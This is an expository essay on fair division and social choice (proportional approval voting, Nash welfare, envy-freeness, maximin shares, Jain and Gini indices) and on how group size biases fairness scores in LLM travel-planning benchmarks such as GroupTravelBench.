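The five voters who get nobody under proportional approval voting have no claim under justified representation, since *n*/*k* is about 18.

Lackner and Skowron calculate the worst result each rule can produce on the measures in the two right-hand columns, as a fraction of the best possible result. When approval voting chooses *k* candidates, it may represent only 1/*k* as many people as the best committee would. It can't do worse, because it always includes the most popular candidate, and *k* candidates can't represent more than *k* times as many people as the most popular one does. With four slots, a planner that maximises total approvals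 may therefore please only a quarter as many people as it could have.

Proportional approval voting always represents at least half of the maximum number of people who could be represented, but it can lose much of the total number of approvals. In the worst case, with *k* slots, it keeps a fraction of the maximum number of approvals that is between 1/(2 + √*k*) and 2/⌊√*k*⌋ − 1/*k*, where ⌊√*k*⌋ is the square root of *k* rounded down. For four slots, that fraction is between 25% and 75%.

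The upper figure applies to any rule that meets even a weak standard of proportionality, as a small example shows. Two of four travellers like the same four activities, and the other two each like one activity that nobody else wants. A proportional plan has to include both of the unusual activities, which leaves two of the four slots for popular ones. Its total benefit is 6, compared with 8 for the four popular activities. In the same kind of example with 100 seats, where 10 blocs of voters agree with one another and 90 each want something different, a proportional rule achieves 19% of the maximum.

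Losses on this scale seem to be uncommon. Lackner and Skowron compared the rules on 243 cases derived from real ballots and 500 random ones, after excluding any that allowed an almost perfect compromise. Proportional approval voting did well on both measures, and they judge it the best compromise between them. *The Price of Justified Representation* (2021) reports that the loss from requiring justified representation is large in the worst case but often small in experiments. According to *Completing Priceable Committees* (2023), rules that meet much stricter standards of proportionality can still give strong guarantees on both the total and the number of people represented, if they fill any leftover seats suitably.

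The exact form of the standard matters. *Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting with Candidate Qualities* (2026) extends the analysis to candidates of unequal quality. One version of justified representation has the same ceiling as before, 2/⌊√*k*⌋ − 1/*k*, but a version based on quality thresholds can force the choice of a committee with little more than 1/*k* of the maximum total benefit.

These bounds depend on the number of seats, not the number of voters. Adding people to a travel party without changing the length of the trip does not affect the bounds, so they cannot explain why fairness would fall as the party grows.

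### The price of fairness

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, obtained bounds that do depend on the number of people. The price of fairness is the fraction of the largest possible total that a group gives up by choosing a fair outcome. They assume that a group can mix any two outcomes, for instance by dividing its time between them, and that the best possible outcome is worth the same to everybody. For *n* people, the price is then at most

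- 1 − (2√*n* − 1)/*n* under the Nash rule, which they call proportional fairness;
- 1 − 4*n*/(*n* + 1)² under the maximin rule.

For two people the limits are about 9% and 11%. They rise to 25% and 36% for four people, and to 35% and 51% for six.

An example with five people reaches the maximin limit exactly and shows why the limit grows with the group. The five share a day. Three want the same activity, and the other two each want a different one. Each person gets 1 point from a full day of the activity they want, so the largest possible total is 3 points, from spending the whole day on the popular activity. The maximin rule splits the day equally among the three activities. Everybody gets ⅓ of a point, for a total of 1⅔, which is 44% below the largest total. Each hour spent on one person's separate wish takes an hour from three people. A larger group can have both more people who want the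 same activity and more people with separate wishes, so the maximin rule can lose a larger share of the total.

The Nash rule gives up less of the total because its division depends on how many people want each thing. Suppose two of four people agree and the other two each want something different. The rule gives half the day to the pair and a quarter to each of the others. The total is 1.5 points instead of 2, a loss of 25%, which is again exactly the limit. Maximin would divide the day into thirds and lose a third of the total.

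Without the assumption of equal best outcomes, the maximin rule can greatly reduce the group's total. If a full day can give Ana 100 points and Ben only 1, the rule gives Ana about 1% of the day, so that each of them gets 0.99 points. The group's total is then about 98% below the largest possible. Ratings that give everyone's favourite the same number satisfy the assumption, but raw counts of satisfied preferences may not, since a traveller who states more preferences can score more points.

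These percentages are upper limits on how much of the total benefit a fair rule gives up. They don't measure how unfair an agent that maximises the total can be. In the original group of two A-lovers and two B-lovers, the price of fairness is zero because the even plan has the largest total, but the all-A plan has the same total and leaves two people with nothing. In the group of six, the even plan gives up a quarter of the total and the Nash plan an eighth, while the all-A plan still leaves the B-lovers with nothing. An agent that maximises the total can therefore leave somebody with nothing even when a fair plan would give up little or no total benefit. Because the limits rise as groups grow, larger groups may face harder trade-offs, but only in the worst case.

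### When the largest total is also fair

When a group divides goods, the utilitarian rule gives each item to whoever values it most. Dickerson, Goldman and colleagues (2014) proved in *The Computational Rise and Fall of Fairness* that this often leads to an envy-free division, in which nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own. They assume that a bundle is worth the sum of its goods to each person, and that the values for each good are drawn at random, independently of the other goods. They also assume that each person is equally likely to be the one who values a good most, and on average values the goods they win more than the goods that others win.

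Suppose that all values are independent random numbers, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and that each good goes to the person who values it most. In a group of six, each person receives a sixth of the goods on average and values each of them at about 0.86. Any other person's bundle contains just as many goods on average, but someone who didn't receive them values them at only about 0.43 each. With this distribution, people value the goods they receive twice as much, on average, as the goods another person receives, whatever the size of the group. With few goods, someone can still get a poor bundle by chance. As the number of goods grows, the total values of the bundles get proportionally closer to their averages, and the probability that anyone envies anyone else falls towards zero.

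The number of goods must grow somewhat faster than the number of people, roughly in proportion to *n* log *n* for *n* people. With fewer goods, there may be no rule that can divide them fairly. If there are fewer goods than people, somebody gets nothing. Dickerson and colleagues show that a small surplus of goods isn't enough either when people's values are independent and follow the same distribution, because too many people share a favourite. In their simulations with 10 people and between 10 and 30 goods, the chance that an envy-free division existed rose steeply from almost 0% to almost 100% as they added goods.

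Real disputes show a similar pattern. *Designing Truthful Mechanisms for Asymptotic Fair Division* (Garg, Narayan and Shen, 2025) cites an analysis of problems people submitted to Spliddit, a website for dividing things fairly. More than 70% of the problems had an envy-free solution, rising to 93% of those with at least three times as many items as people.

The theorem can still hold when people's tastes are correlated, depending on the kind of correlation. Dickerson and colleagues allow some goods to be more valuable to everybody. In one of their distributions, each good has a common base value and people's individual values vary around it. Nobody has a systematic advantage, so the utilitarian division is still likely to be envy-free.

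The result does fail when differences between people are lasting. Bai and Gölz (2021), in *Envy-Free and Pareto-Optimal Allocations for Agents with Asymmetric Random Valuations*, note that if one person tends to have higher utility for most items, the utilitarian rule gives that person most of them. They conclude that the rule is fair in the earlier model only because everyone there is equally likely to value an item most. They propose multiplying each person's values by a constant, chosen so that everyone is equally likely to have the highest scaled value, and then giving each item to the person whose scaled value is highest. With enough items, the resulting division is very likely to be envy-free, and no other division would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Scaling everyone's values to the same sum is not enough.

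Garg and colleagues go further by allowing correlated values as well as unequal chances of valuing an item most. They require only that nobody's average value is close to zero and that every two people disagree somewhat about the items' relative worth. An envy-free division is still likely if there are enough items, but their method isn't designed to maximize total benefit. In effect, it gives everyone the same budget to bid with, divides each item in proportion to the bids, and then uses a lottery to turn the fractional shares into whole items. When the utilitarian rule leaves people envious in such cases, a different rule would probably have prevented the envy, so scarcity isn't the cause.

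None of these theorems covers a shared itinerary, where there are no separate bundles to envy. If the six travellers divide four A-tickets and four B-tickets, the four A-lovers can have one A-ticket each and the two B-lovers two B-tickets each. The B-lovers benefit from being in the minority because they have less competition for the tickets they want. When everyone has to attend the same activities, being in the minority is a disadvantage because they have fewer allies.

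Fresh draws also matter for shared decisions. Suppose the group of six chooses between two activities in each of four slots, and each person's preference is set by a new coin toss every time. If they always follow the majority and toss a coin to break ties, each person misses out on about 34% of the slots on average. A particular person has a 1.4% chance of missing all four, so the chance that this happens to anyone is below 9%. It was 66% in the A/B example, where each person's taste stays the same all day. With only one slot, somebody loses everything unless all six agree, and they agree only about 3% of the time. Maximizing total benefit therefore treats people roughly equally over many decisions if the majorities keep changing, but not if the same people are outvoted every time or if there are too few decisions for luck to even out.

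### Why the Nash product stands out

Envy-freeness is impossible when two people want the same single item, so theorists usually settle for envy-freeness up to one good (EF1). Hsu (2025), in *Fair Division of Indivisible Items*, gives the example of two $1 coins and a $5 note. If Alice gets one coin and Bob gets the other coin and the note, the division is EF1 because Alice would no longer envy Bob if she ignored the note. Yet Alice has $1 and Bob has $6. EF1 can therefore be quite lenient when one item is worth much more than the rest, and so can experiments that score agents by it.

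EF1 is still strict enough that some aggregation rules fail it. Suppose Ana and Ben divide ten identical vouchers, each worth 3 points to Ana and 1 point to Ben. The utilitarian rule gives Ana all ten. The maximin rule gives Ana three and Ben seven, for utilities of 9 and 7. Both divisions violate EF1, which lets a person ignore only one voucher in the other's share. Ben would have to ignore ten to stop envying Ana under the utilitarian rule, and Ana would have to ignore four to stop envying Ben under maximin. The Nash rule gives them five each, which satisfies EF1. Ana's higher points don't affect this division, because multiplying one person's points by a constant doesn't change which division the Nash rule picks.

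Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues proved that the Nash rule always satisfies EF1 when the values of goods add up and it is possible to give everyone something they value. Yuen and Suksompong (2023), in *Extending the Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare*, proved that among rules that maximise some function of people's utilities, it is the only one that does so. This left open whether other rules might satisfy a weaker guarantee, such as envy-freeness up to two goods or ten.

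In *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare*, Celine, Suksompong and Teh (2026) prove that, for every number of people *n* and every fixed *k*, only the Nash rule guarantees envy-freeness up to *k* goods. The same holds for a weaker standard, which requires that each person can reach 1/*n* of the total value, as they see it, by adding *k* more goods to their bundle. The theorem assumes that the function being maximized is continuous and rises whenever anyone's utility does, at least while everyone's utility is positive.

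The vouchers show how the other rules fail. With 100 of them, maximin gives Ana 25 and Ben 75, so Ana would have to ignore 50 of Ben's. This gap grows with the number of vouchers and eventually exceeds any fixed allowance. The proof also uses identical goods, dividing a fixed amount of value into more and more pieces. An allowance of *k* goods then becomes negligible, so people have to receive nearly equal numbers of goods, however much each person values them. Celine and colleagues deduce from this that multiplying one person's utility by any number and dividing another's by the same number must leave the function's value unchanged. Only functions of the product of people's utilities have this property.

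These results make a strong case for the Nash rule if fairness means the absence of envy. Envy is judged by comparing two bundles from one person's point of view, so it never requires comparing Ana's points with Ben's, and a rule that satisfies EF1 cannot depend on such comparisons. Someone who believes that Ana really benefits three times as much from each voucher may reasonably prefer a division that takes this into account. The maximin division looks unfair when we count vouchers, but it brings the two closer in well-being than the equal split, which gives Ana 15 points and Ben 5.

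The uniqueness result also depends on allowing utilities to be any numbers. If they are all whole numbers, a rule that scores a utility of n as 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/n, as proportional approval voting does, satisfies EF1 too. Celine and colleagues note that this rule sometimes achieves a higher total utility than the Nash rule.

### Why Arrow's theorem doesn't settle the matter

The best-known impossibility result in social choice theory, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, concerns procedures that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group. Arrow required a procedure to work for every possible combination of rankings and to follow any preference that everybody shares. The group's ranking of two options must also depend only on how people rank those two, a condition called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. He proved that the only procedures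 that meet these conditions are dictatorships, in which the group always adopts one particular person's strict preferences. Because the theorem covers only procedures that work from rankings, it doesn't show that no agent can treat a group fairly.

The difficulty comes from how little information rankings contain. Suppose one person ranks the mountains first, then the coast, then the city. A second ranks the coast first, then the city, then the mountains. A third ranks the city first, then the mountains, then the coast. The group prefers the mountains to the coast, the coast to the city, and the city to the mountains, each by two votes to one. The rankings don't show whether the third person's dislike of the coast is strong or slight.

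Arrow's problem disappears when utilities can be compared between people. Adding up utilities works for any combination of utilities, respects unanimous preferences, compares two options without looking at a third (independence), and makes nobody a dictator. Leximin meets the same conditions. An agent that knows only how people rank their options still faces the problem, but it can relax one of the conditions. For example, it could award points for each place in a ranking, which violates independence. That may produce awkward results when somebody adds or withdraws an option, but it doesn't mean that one person ends up with much less than the others.

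Arrow's theorem applies equally to groups of two and six, so it couldn't explain a decline from one to the other. Meeting his conditions also isn't enough to make an outcome fair. If people only divide activities into those they like and those they don't, ranking activities by number of approvals meets all of his conditions, but in the group of six it fills all four slots with A-activities.

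## How fairness indices are computed and how group size changes them

Suppose an agent's plan gives six travellers utilities of 10, 9, 9, 8, 8 and 2, for a total of 46 and an average of 7.67. A fairness index turns these six numbers into one score, but one common index gives this plan 20% and another gives it 90%. Some indices also tend to fall as groups grow, even if nobody's treatment changes.

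### Indices based on utilities

The min–max ratio is the lowest utility divided by the highest, min *u*ᵢ / max *u*ᵢ, which is 2/10 or 20% for this plan. It ignores everyone in between. If three users receive $1, $3 and $5, the ratio is 1/5, and it is still 1/5 if the middle user gets $4. Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), in *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination*, rejected the ratio partly for this reason when looking for an index to judge how computer networks share their capacity.

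The maximin rule maximises the minimum utility, min *u*ᵢ. This minimum depends only on the worst-off person, so unlike the ratio, it doesn't improve when the best-off person loses something. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) use the gap between the best-off and the worst-off, max *u*ᵢ − min *u*ᵢ, which is 8 points here. They call an outcome equitable if it minimises this gap. Both the gap and the ratio require everyone's points to be comparable, but only the ratio also requires a meaningful zero.

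The Gini coefficient takes every pair of people into account:

*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ| / (2*n*² × average utility)

The six travellers form 15 pairs, and the differences within those pairs add up to 44. The formula counts each pair twice, so the numerator is 88. The denominator is 2 × 36 × 7.67, or 552, which gives a Gini coefficient of about 0.16, where 0 means equal shares. The traveller with 2 points appears in only five of the 15 pairs, and the small differences in the other ten keep the coefficient low.

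Jain and colleagues proposed an index that now bears Jain's name:

*J* = (Σ*u*ᵢ)² / (*n* × Σ*u*ᵢ²)

For the travellers this is 46² / (6 × 394), or about 0.90. The index is 1 when everyone has the same amount, and 1/*n* when one of *n* people has everything. If *k* of them share equally and the others get nothing, it equals *k*/*n*, so a scheme that gives $2 each to 10 people out of 100 is 10% fair. The index depends only on the standard deviation divided by the average. Engineers use it to compare ways of sharing network capacity or balancing the load on a distributed system, according to *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness* (2025).

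Jain's index measures equality, not benefit, so it can fall when one person gains and nobody loses. Jain and colleagues prove that a small gain for one person raises the index only if that person has less than Σ*u*ᵢ²/Σ*u*ᵢ, which is about 8.6 for this plan. Giving a little more to a traveller who already has 9 points therefore lowers the index.

The geometric-mean form of Nash welfare is (*u*₁ × *u*₂ × … × *u*ₙ)^(1/*n*). The product of the six utilities is 103,680 and its sixth root is about 6.9. This index uses everyone's utility and gives extra weight to people with little, but it depends on both the size of the benefits and how evenly they are shared. Doubling every utility doubles the geometric mean but leaves the ratio, the Gini coefficient and Jain's index unchanged.

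The next table compares the plan with three others.

| | 10, 9, 9, 8, 8, 2 | 10, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 9, 9, 9, 3, 3, 3 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | **7.67** | 3.33 | 6 | 4 |
| Lowest utility | 2 | 2 | 3 | **4** |
| Min–max ratio | 20% | 20% | 33% | **100%** |
| Gini (0 is equal) | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.25 | **0** |
| Jain | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.80 | **1** |
| Geometric mean | **6.9** | 2.6 | 5.2 | 4 |

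The first two plans have the same min–max ratio, although the first leaves one traveller with low utility and the second leaves five. Jain and colleagues also prove that if the highest utility is *K* times the lowest, their index is at least 4*K*/(*K* + 1)². For *K* = 5 this minimum is 0.56, and the second plan's index equals it. The first plan's index is very close to the highest possible for six people with the same ratio.

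The choice between the first and third plans depends on the index. The third scores better on the lowest utility and the min–max ratio, while the first scores better on the Gini coefficient, Jain's index and the geometric mean. A Jain index of 0.90 does not rule out the neglect of one traveller, and a min–max ratio of 20% gives little information about the general spread of benefits. The last plan gets a perfect score on every index that measures only equality, although five of the six travellers have at most half as much as under the first plan.

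### Tests for divided goods

When each good goes to one person, researchers usually check whether the division passes a fairness test. *Improved Maximin Share Guarantee for Additive Valuations* (2025) divides these tests into envy-based tests, which compare a person's bundle with other people's, and share-based tests, which compare it with a benchmark that depends only on that person's values and the number of people.

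*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) includes a scenario in which four pirates divide ten pieces of treasure. One pirate values the whole treasure at $236 and gets a trophy they value at $43 and a jacket they value at $30. Proportionality, one of the fairness benchmarks, requires each of *n* people to get at least 1/*n* of the total by their own valuation. This pirate's bundle meets that requirement because it is worth $73 to them, and a quarter of the total is $59.

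The maximin share is a less demanding benchmark. Each person imagines sorting all the goods into *n* bundles and then receiving the worst one. The maximin share is the most they could be sure of getting:

MMSᵢ = max over all divisions (*T*₁, …, *T*ₙ) of min{*v*ᵢ(*T*₁), …, *v*ᵢ(*T*ₙ)}

where *v*ᵢ(*T*) is the value of bundle *T* to person *i*. The pirate's most even division has bundles worth $55, $58, $61 and $62, so the maximin share is $55. It can never exceed the proportional share, because the worst of *n* bundles can't be worth more than the average. Hsu compares the idea to Rawls's original position, since people choose a division without being able to favour themselves.

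The pirate can check both benchmarks without knowing who got the rest of the treasure. Envy-freeness does require knowing this, because *v*ᵢ(*A*ᵢ) ≥ *v*ᵢ(*A*ⱼ) must hold for every two people *i* and *j*, where *A*ᵢ is the bundle person *i* receives. EF1 lets person *i* ignore the most valuable good in *A*ⱼ, while the stricter envy-freeness up to any good (EFX) requires the envy to disappear whichever good they ignore. None of these tests compares one person's utility with another's.

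Hosseini and Khanna give an example with two people and three goods. One person values the goods at 45, 20 and 35, and the other at 35, 40 and 25. Each person's values add up to 100, so each has a proportional share of 50. Their maximin shares are 45 and 40, respectively.

| First person gets | Second person gets | Utilities | Envy-free | EF1 | Both get their maximin share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
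| Good 1 | Good 2 | 45, 40 | yes | yes | yes |
| Good 3 | Good 1 | 35, 35 | no | yes | no |
| Good 1 | Goods 2 and 3 | 45, 65 | no | yes | yes |
| Goods 1 and 3 | Good 2 | 80, 40 | no | yes | yes |

The second division has the smallest gap, the third has the highest minimum and the fourth has the largest total. The first two leave one good unused, and no division that uses all three goods is envy-free. All four satisfy EF1, so a report that an agent "achieved EF1" would not show which one it chose. None of the four gives both people their proportional share.

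A division that passes a strict envy test may still give someone much less than their maximin share. Qin (2026), in *Tight Maximin Share Guarantees of EFX and PMMS*, proves that EFX guarantees each person only 10/17 of their maximin share, or about 59%. The same limit applies to PMMS, a test based on how each pair of people could redivide their combined goods.

Proportionality and the maximin share test require less for each person as the group grows. If each person values all the goods together at 100, a proportional share is worth at least 50 in a pair but only about 17 in a group of six, so the min–max ratio that proportionality guarantees falls from 50% to about 17%. With five identical goods, the maximin share is two goods in a pair, one good in groups of three to five, and nothing in a group of six. Giving all five goods to one of six people therefore passes the maximin share test,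 though it fails EF1.

Envy-freeness is harder to satisfy in larger groups because it requires more comparisons. A pair requires two, while a group of six requires 30. If each comparison independently had a 5% chance of revealing envy, about 90% of pairs would be envy-free, but only about 21% of groups of six would be.

Sometimes no division can give everyone their maximin share. Two people can always get theirs if one divides the goods as evenly as possible and the other chooses first. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *(1 − ε)-MMS Allocations*, cite a three-person example in which every division leaves someone with at most 39/40 of their share, and a four-person example where the limit is 20/21. These shortfalls are small, and Hsu notes that everyone can get their full share if the goods outnumber the people by five or fewer. In a group of any size, everyone can always get at least 7/9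 of their share.

In November 2026, Lin and colleagues proved that the best possible guarantee approaches the full maximin share as groups grow. Feige and Grinberg (2026) independently proved the same result in *Approximate MMS allocations for large number of agents*. So larger groups don't always make fairness harder to achieve, at least by this standard. But the theorem concerns very large groups and gives no useful guarantee for a group of six. Lin and colleagues show that the shortfall is at most a constant times (log log *n* / log *n*)^(1/8), and the second factor is still about 0.8 for a million people.

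### How group size changes an index on its own

Suppose each traveller's utility is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 10, whatever the group's size, so nobody has an advantage. The expected average utility is 5 at every size, but the min–max ratio falls on average as the group grows.

Given the highest utility, the other *n* − 1 utilities are equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and that number, so as fractions of it they are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. *Sorted Random Numbers* shows that *k* such numbers divide the interval into *k* + 1 parts of equal average length. The *n* − 1 fractions therefore create *n* parts, and the lowest fraction, which is the min–max ratio, is 1/*n* on average. This expected ratio falls from 50% for two people to 33% for three, 25% for four, 20% for five and 17% for six.

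This effect could explain at least part of the decline in Cheng and colleagues' travel benchmark, where the ratio fell from about 75% to about 35% over the same group sizes. Its size depends on how widely utilities vary. If they are uniformly distributed between 5 and 10, the expected ratio falls only from 81% to 62%, so multiplying every score by *n* would not be a valid correction. If everyone in a group has the same tastes and gets the same utility, the ratio stays at 100%.

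The expected gap between the best-off and the worst-off also widens as the group grows. For independent draws from a normal distribution, it is 1.13 standard deviations with two people and 2.53 with six. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, the expected gap rises from 1.7 to 3.8 points. The gap and the min–max ratio both depend on extremes, and a larger group has more chances to include one. Adding a person to a group whose utilities are all positive can never raise the min–max ratio if the others' utilities stay the same. The ratio falls if the newcomer is worse off or better off than everyone else, and otherwise it stays the same.

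Other indices also change with group size, but less. The next table gives their average values for the utilities between 0 and 10.

| People | Average utility | Lowest utility | Min–max ratio | Gini | Jain | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3.3 | 50% | 0.19 | 0.85 | 4.4 |
| 6 | 5 | 1.4 | 17% | 0.29 | 0.77 | 4.0 |
| Very many | 5 | 0 | 0% | 0.33 | 0.75 | 3.7 |

As the group grows, the lowest utility and the min–max ratio approach zero under almost any random variation that includes very low utilities, so both will look very poor in a large enough group. The Gini coefficient, Jain's index and the geometric mean settle at values that reflect how much utilities vary overall.

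*The Small-Sample Bias of the Gini Coefficient* (Deltas, 2003) shows that the Gini coefficient understates inequality in small populations, and that this has often misled researchers about trends in how concentrated industries are. The formula averages the differences across all *n*² pairs, including *n* pairs that match each person with themselves and always have a difference of zero. These make up half of the pairs in a group of two but only a sixth in a group of six. When one person has everything, the coefficient is therefore (*n* − 1)/*n*. Shi and colleagues give 1 as the value for that case, but with their 12 recipients the formula gives 11/12.

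The usual correction multiplies the coefficient by *n*/(*n* − 1), which is equivalent to leaving out the zeros. It changes the averages in the table from 0.19 and 0.29 to 0.39 and 0.35, which reduces the gap from 0.10 to 0.04 but reverses its direction. *Mind the Income Gap* (2021) derives a more accurate correction that also accounts for how the average varies from sample to sample.

Jain and colleagues list "population size independence" among the properties a good index should have, and say the min–max ratio has it. They mean that one can calculate the index for any number of users. This is a much weaker property than having the same expected value for every group size.

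One way to make the min–max ratio comparable across group sizes is to calculate it for every pair in the group and take the average. If utilities are drawn independently from the same distribution, the expected average is the same for two people as for six. For the plan with utilities of 10, 9, 9, 8, 8 and 2, the average is 67%, while the ratio for the whole group is 20%. But averaging also makes one neglected traveller count for less in a larger group, because that traveller appears in a smaller share of the pairs. Anyone who thinks that letting down one person in six is as bad as letting down one in two has a moral reason to prefer the original ratio. They would then have to accept that it tends to fall as the group grows, and compare it with what was achievable at each size.

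### Zero and negative utilities

Every index that uses a ratio depends on where the utility scale starts. Adding 10 points to each of the six travellers' utilities raises the min–max ratio from 20% to 60%, lowers the Gini coefficient from 0.16 to 0.07 and raises Jain's index from 0.90 to 0.98, even though the gaps between their utilities stay the same.

One person with zero utility makes both the min–max ratio and Nash welfare zero, and larger groups are more likely to include such a person. If each traveller independently has a 10% chance of getting nothing, 19% of pairs and 47% of groups of six will include at least one person with nothing.

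Negative utilities are worse because they can make fairness scores meaningless. Cheng and colleagues give an itinerary points for satisfying a traveller's wishes and deduct points for violating their aversions or their limits on budget and activity. Unfulfilled wishes and respected aversions don't change the score. A traveller's utility can therefore fall below zero if the itinerary includes few places they asked for and one they refused to visit.

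When utilities are negative, the benchmark's formula as written can give a much more equal pair a lower score. It gives −20% for utilities of −2 and 10, but −200% for −2 and 1. For −4 and −1 it gives 400%, and it is undefined if the highest utility is zero. The benchmark averages scores over tasks, so a few such values could distort an average unless the experimenters exclude or limit them. Negative utilities also distort the Gini coefficient, which is 4.5 for utilities of 10 and −8, far above its normal maximum. Jain and colleagues require non-negative utilities for their index. For 10 and −8 it is about 0.01, below its normal minimum for two people.

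### Longer wish lists

When a score counts satisfied wishes, people who list more wishes can score higher. Suppose Dana lists ten strong wishes and Eve lists three, and each satisfied wish is worth two points. A plan that satisfies all of them gives Dana 20 points and Eve 6, so the min–max ratio is 30% even though both got everything they asked for. A plan that satisfies only three of Dana's wishes and all of Eve's gives both 6 points and a ratio of 100%, even though seven of Dana's wishes went unsatisfied.

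Travellers in Cheng and colleagues' benchmark have about 23 recorded preferences on average, including things to avoid. Any difference in how many preferences travellers have can lower the fairness score, even if the agent neglects no one. This is more likely in larger groups, which have more chances to include both someone with a long list and someone with a short one.

When users ask for different amounts, Jain and colleagues suggest dividing what each user receives by what that user asked for and capping the result at 1. In the first plan Dana and Eve would then both score 1, and in the second Dana would score 0.3 and Eve 1.

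The length of the list isn't always the right denominator, however. Someone who names thirty attractions for a weekend could not visit them all even when travelling alone. A better denominator is the person's best attainable outcome, meaning the utility they would get from the best feasible plan made only for them. If utilities can be negative, the scale also needs a lower reference point, such as staying at home:

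scaled utility = (*u*ᵢ − fallbackᵢ) / (bestᵢ − fallbackᵢ)

With this scaling, 0 means "no better than staying at home" and 1 means "as good as it could have been". A plan worse than staying at home still scores below zero, and the experimenter should report such cases separately. Scaling also treats everyone's best outcome as equally valuable, which is open to the objection about people with expensive tastes. Still, comparing how far the agent served each person is closer to what a fairness score should measure than comparing how many wishes each person listed.

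### Scores that multiply fairness by efficiency

Some benchmarks combine fairness and total benefit in a single number. Shi and colleagues use

score = (1 − Gini) × return on investment

where the return is the number of tasks solved divided by their cost. Multiplying prevents an allocator from doing well with a value near zero on either side. But it also fixes an exchange rate between the two. An allocator with a fairness of 0.9 and a return of 40 scores 36, and so does one with a fairness of 0.3 and a return of 120. Whether those two are equally good is a moral question, and the formula settles it without an argument. In their tests, a simple rule that favoured the recipients with the best returns outscored all 20 models despite a fairness of only 0.25.

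The product has a natural meaning when efficiency is the average of the same utilities that the Gini coefficient compares. In that case, average × (1 − Gini) is the expected utility of the worse-off of two people picked at random, where the same person can be picked twice. For the six travellers, it is 6.4. The score of Shi and colleagues doesn't have this interpretation, because its Gini coefficient compares how many tasks recipients were assigned, while the return measures how cheaply they solved them.

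Group size also affects a product of this kind, because the lowest possible value of 1 − Gini is 1/*n*. Inequality can at most halve a pair's score, but it can cut the score of a group of 12 by more than nine tenths. Reporting fairness and efficiency separately lets readers see which of the two changed and decide for themselves how to weigh them.

### What a comparison across group sizes needs

To test whether an agent treats larger groups less fairly, an experimenter has to keep the rest of the task the same. The cleanest design starts with groups of six and removes members at random to form smaller groups, keeping the same destination, budget and number of days. Otherwise the larger groups may differ in ways unrelated to their size. The experimenter should also scale each person's utility to the best outcome that person could get in the task, so that differences in wish lists don't look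 like unfairness.

The experimenter also needs a baseline score from a planner that ignores everyone's preferences. Choosing at random among feasible plans provides one and shows how much an index changes with group size alone. If the agent's min–max ratio falls from 60% to 25% while the random baseline falls from 50% to 17%, most of the decline reflects the index and the task. A random process rarely achieves perfect equality, even though it favours nobody. In tests by Shi and colleagues, randomly assigning tasks to 12 recipients gave a fairness of about 0.82, which is a more informative reference point than a perfect score of 1.

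A maximin baseline gives the upper end of the range, which is the most that the worst-off person could have had. Suppose a group chooses among 20 plans, and each plan gives each person an independent random utility between 0 and 10. A planner that always follows the maximin rule leaves the worst-off person with an average of 8.1 in a pair but only 4.4 in a group of six. The decline is entirely because it is harder to find one plan that suits six people than one that suits two. A random choice leaves the worst-off person with an average of 3.3 in a pair and 1.4 in a group of six. An agent that leaves the worst-off person with 6 in pairs and 3 in groups of six is therefore a little more than halfway from the random result to the best possible one at both sizes, even though the worst-off person's utility has halved.

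A utilitarian baseline helps explain a poor result by showing how the worst-off person fares when a planner maximizes the total benefit and ignores its distribution. If the agent's total is slightly lower than the utilitarian planner's and its lowest utility is similar, its choices resemble that planner's. If both are well below the utilitarian planner's, the agent more likely plans badly or has misunderstood what people want. If the utilitarian and maximin planners choose much the same plans in small groups but different ones in large groups, the trade-off between total benefit and lowest utility has grown. The experimenter needs these baselines at every group size because a single reference value calculated for pairs could not separate these explanations.

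The baselines are easy to calculate for a short menu of options, but not for open-ended travel planning. Cheng and colleagues explain that they can't scale group utility from 0 to 100 because there are too many possible itineraries to find the best one. An experimenter could use a fixed set of ready-made plans, or treat the best plan any planner found as a lower limit on what was possible. The second method underestimates the achievable result, perhaps by more in large groups, where the search is harder.

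## A travel-planning benchmark with groups of two to six people

GroupTravelBench consists of 650 trips that an LLM agent has to plan for groups whose members want different things. Cheng and colleagues released it in May 2026, using places, opening hours and ticket prices from real Chinese map and travel data. The trips last two to seven days and cover one to three cities. Each simulated traveller is based on the anonymised profile of a real person, from which a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote a list of preferences.

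Each preference has one of four strengths: must, prefer, avoid or reject. For example, in a party of three on a week's trip to Haikou, Sanya and Wanning, the boyfriend insists on flying and would rather avoid trains. He can spend up to 6,800 yuan, wants at most four sights a day, and refuses to visit one particular temple in each city.

The agent doesn't see this list. Each traveller opens the group chat by revealing one to three preferences, and the agent has to ask about the rest. It may question only one person per message, about one to three items. Another language model plays the travellers. They answer the agent's questions, but they may not volunteer a preference unless a proposal violates one of their strong ones.

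When two people's preferences clash, the agent can ask one of them to give way. About 54% of the travellers are open to compromise, but only a limited number of times, and the others always refuse. The agent can also split the group for an activity. Splitting it in two carries a one-point penalty, which lowers the average by half a point in a pair but only a sixth of a point in a group of six. The conversation ends when the agent presents an itinerary, so nobody can ask for changes.

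The utility and fairness scores use people's preferences as they stand after any compromises. If the boyfriend agrees to visit one of the temples, his refusal is removed from the list and he no longer loses two points for the visit, even if he likes the temple no better than before. A group whose members compromise easily can therefore score higher than a less flexible group with the same itinerary.

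### Agents with instructions to maximise the total

Cheng and colleagues explained to every agent how preferences earn points and told it, "Your goal is to maximize the total score", meaning the sum over all travellers. They repeated this goal to agents that ran out of turns. They also asked for a plan that satisfies everyone as much as possible, but didn't mention the fairness score in the instructions.

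The benchmark therefore can't show whether agents would put the total ahead of the worst-off traveller if nobody told them to. An agent that gave up three points of the total to give that traveller a better trip would have disobeyed its instructions. The models in Du's small tests could follow the maximin rule when told to, so a different instruction might have changed the itineraries here too.

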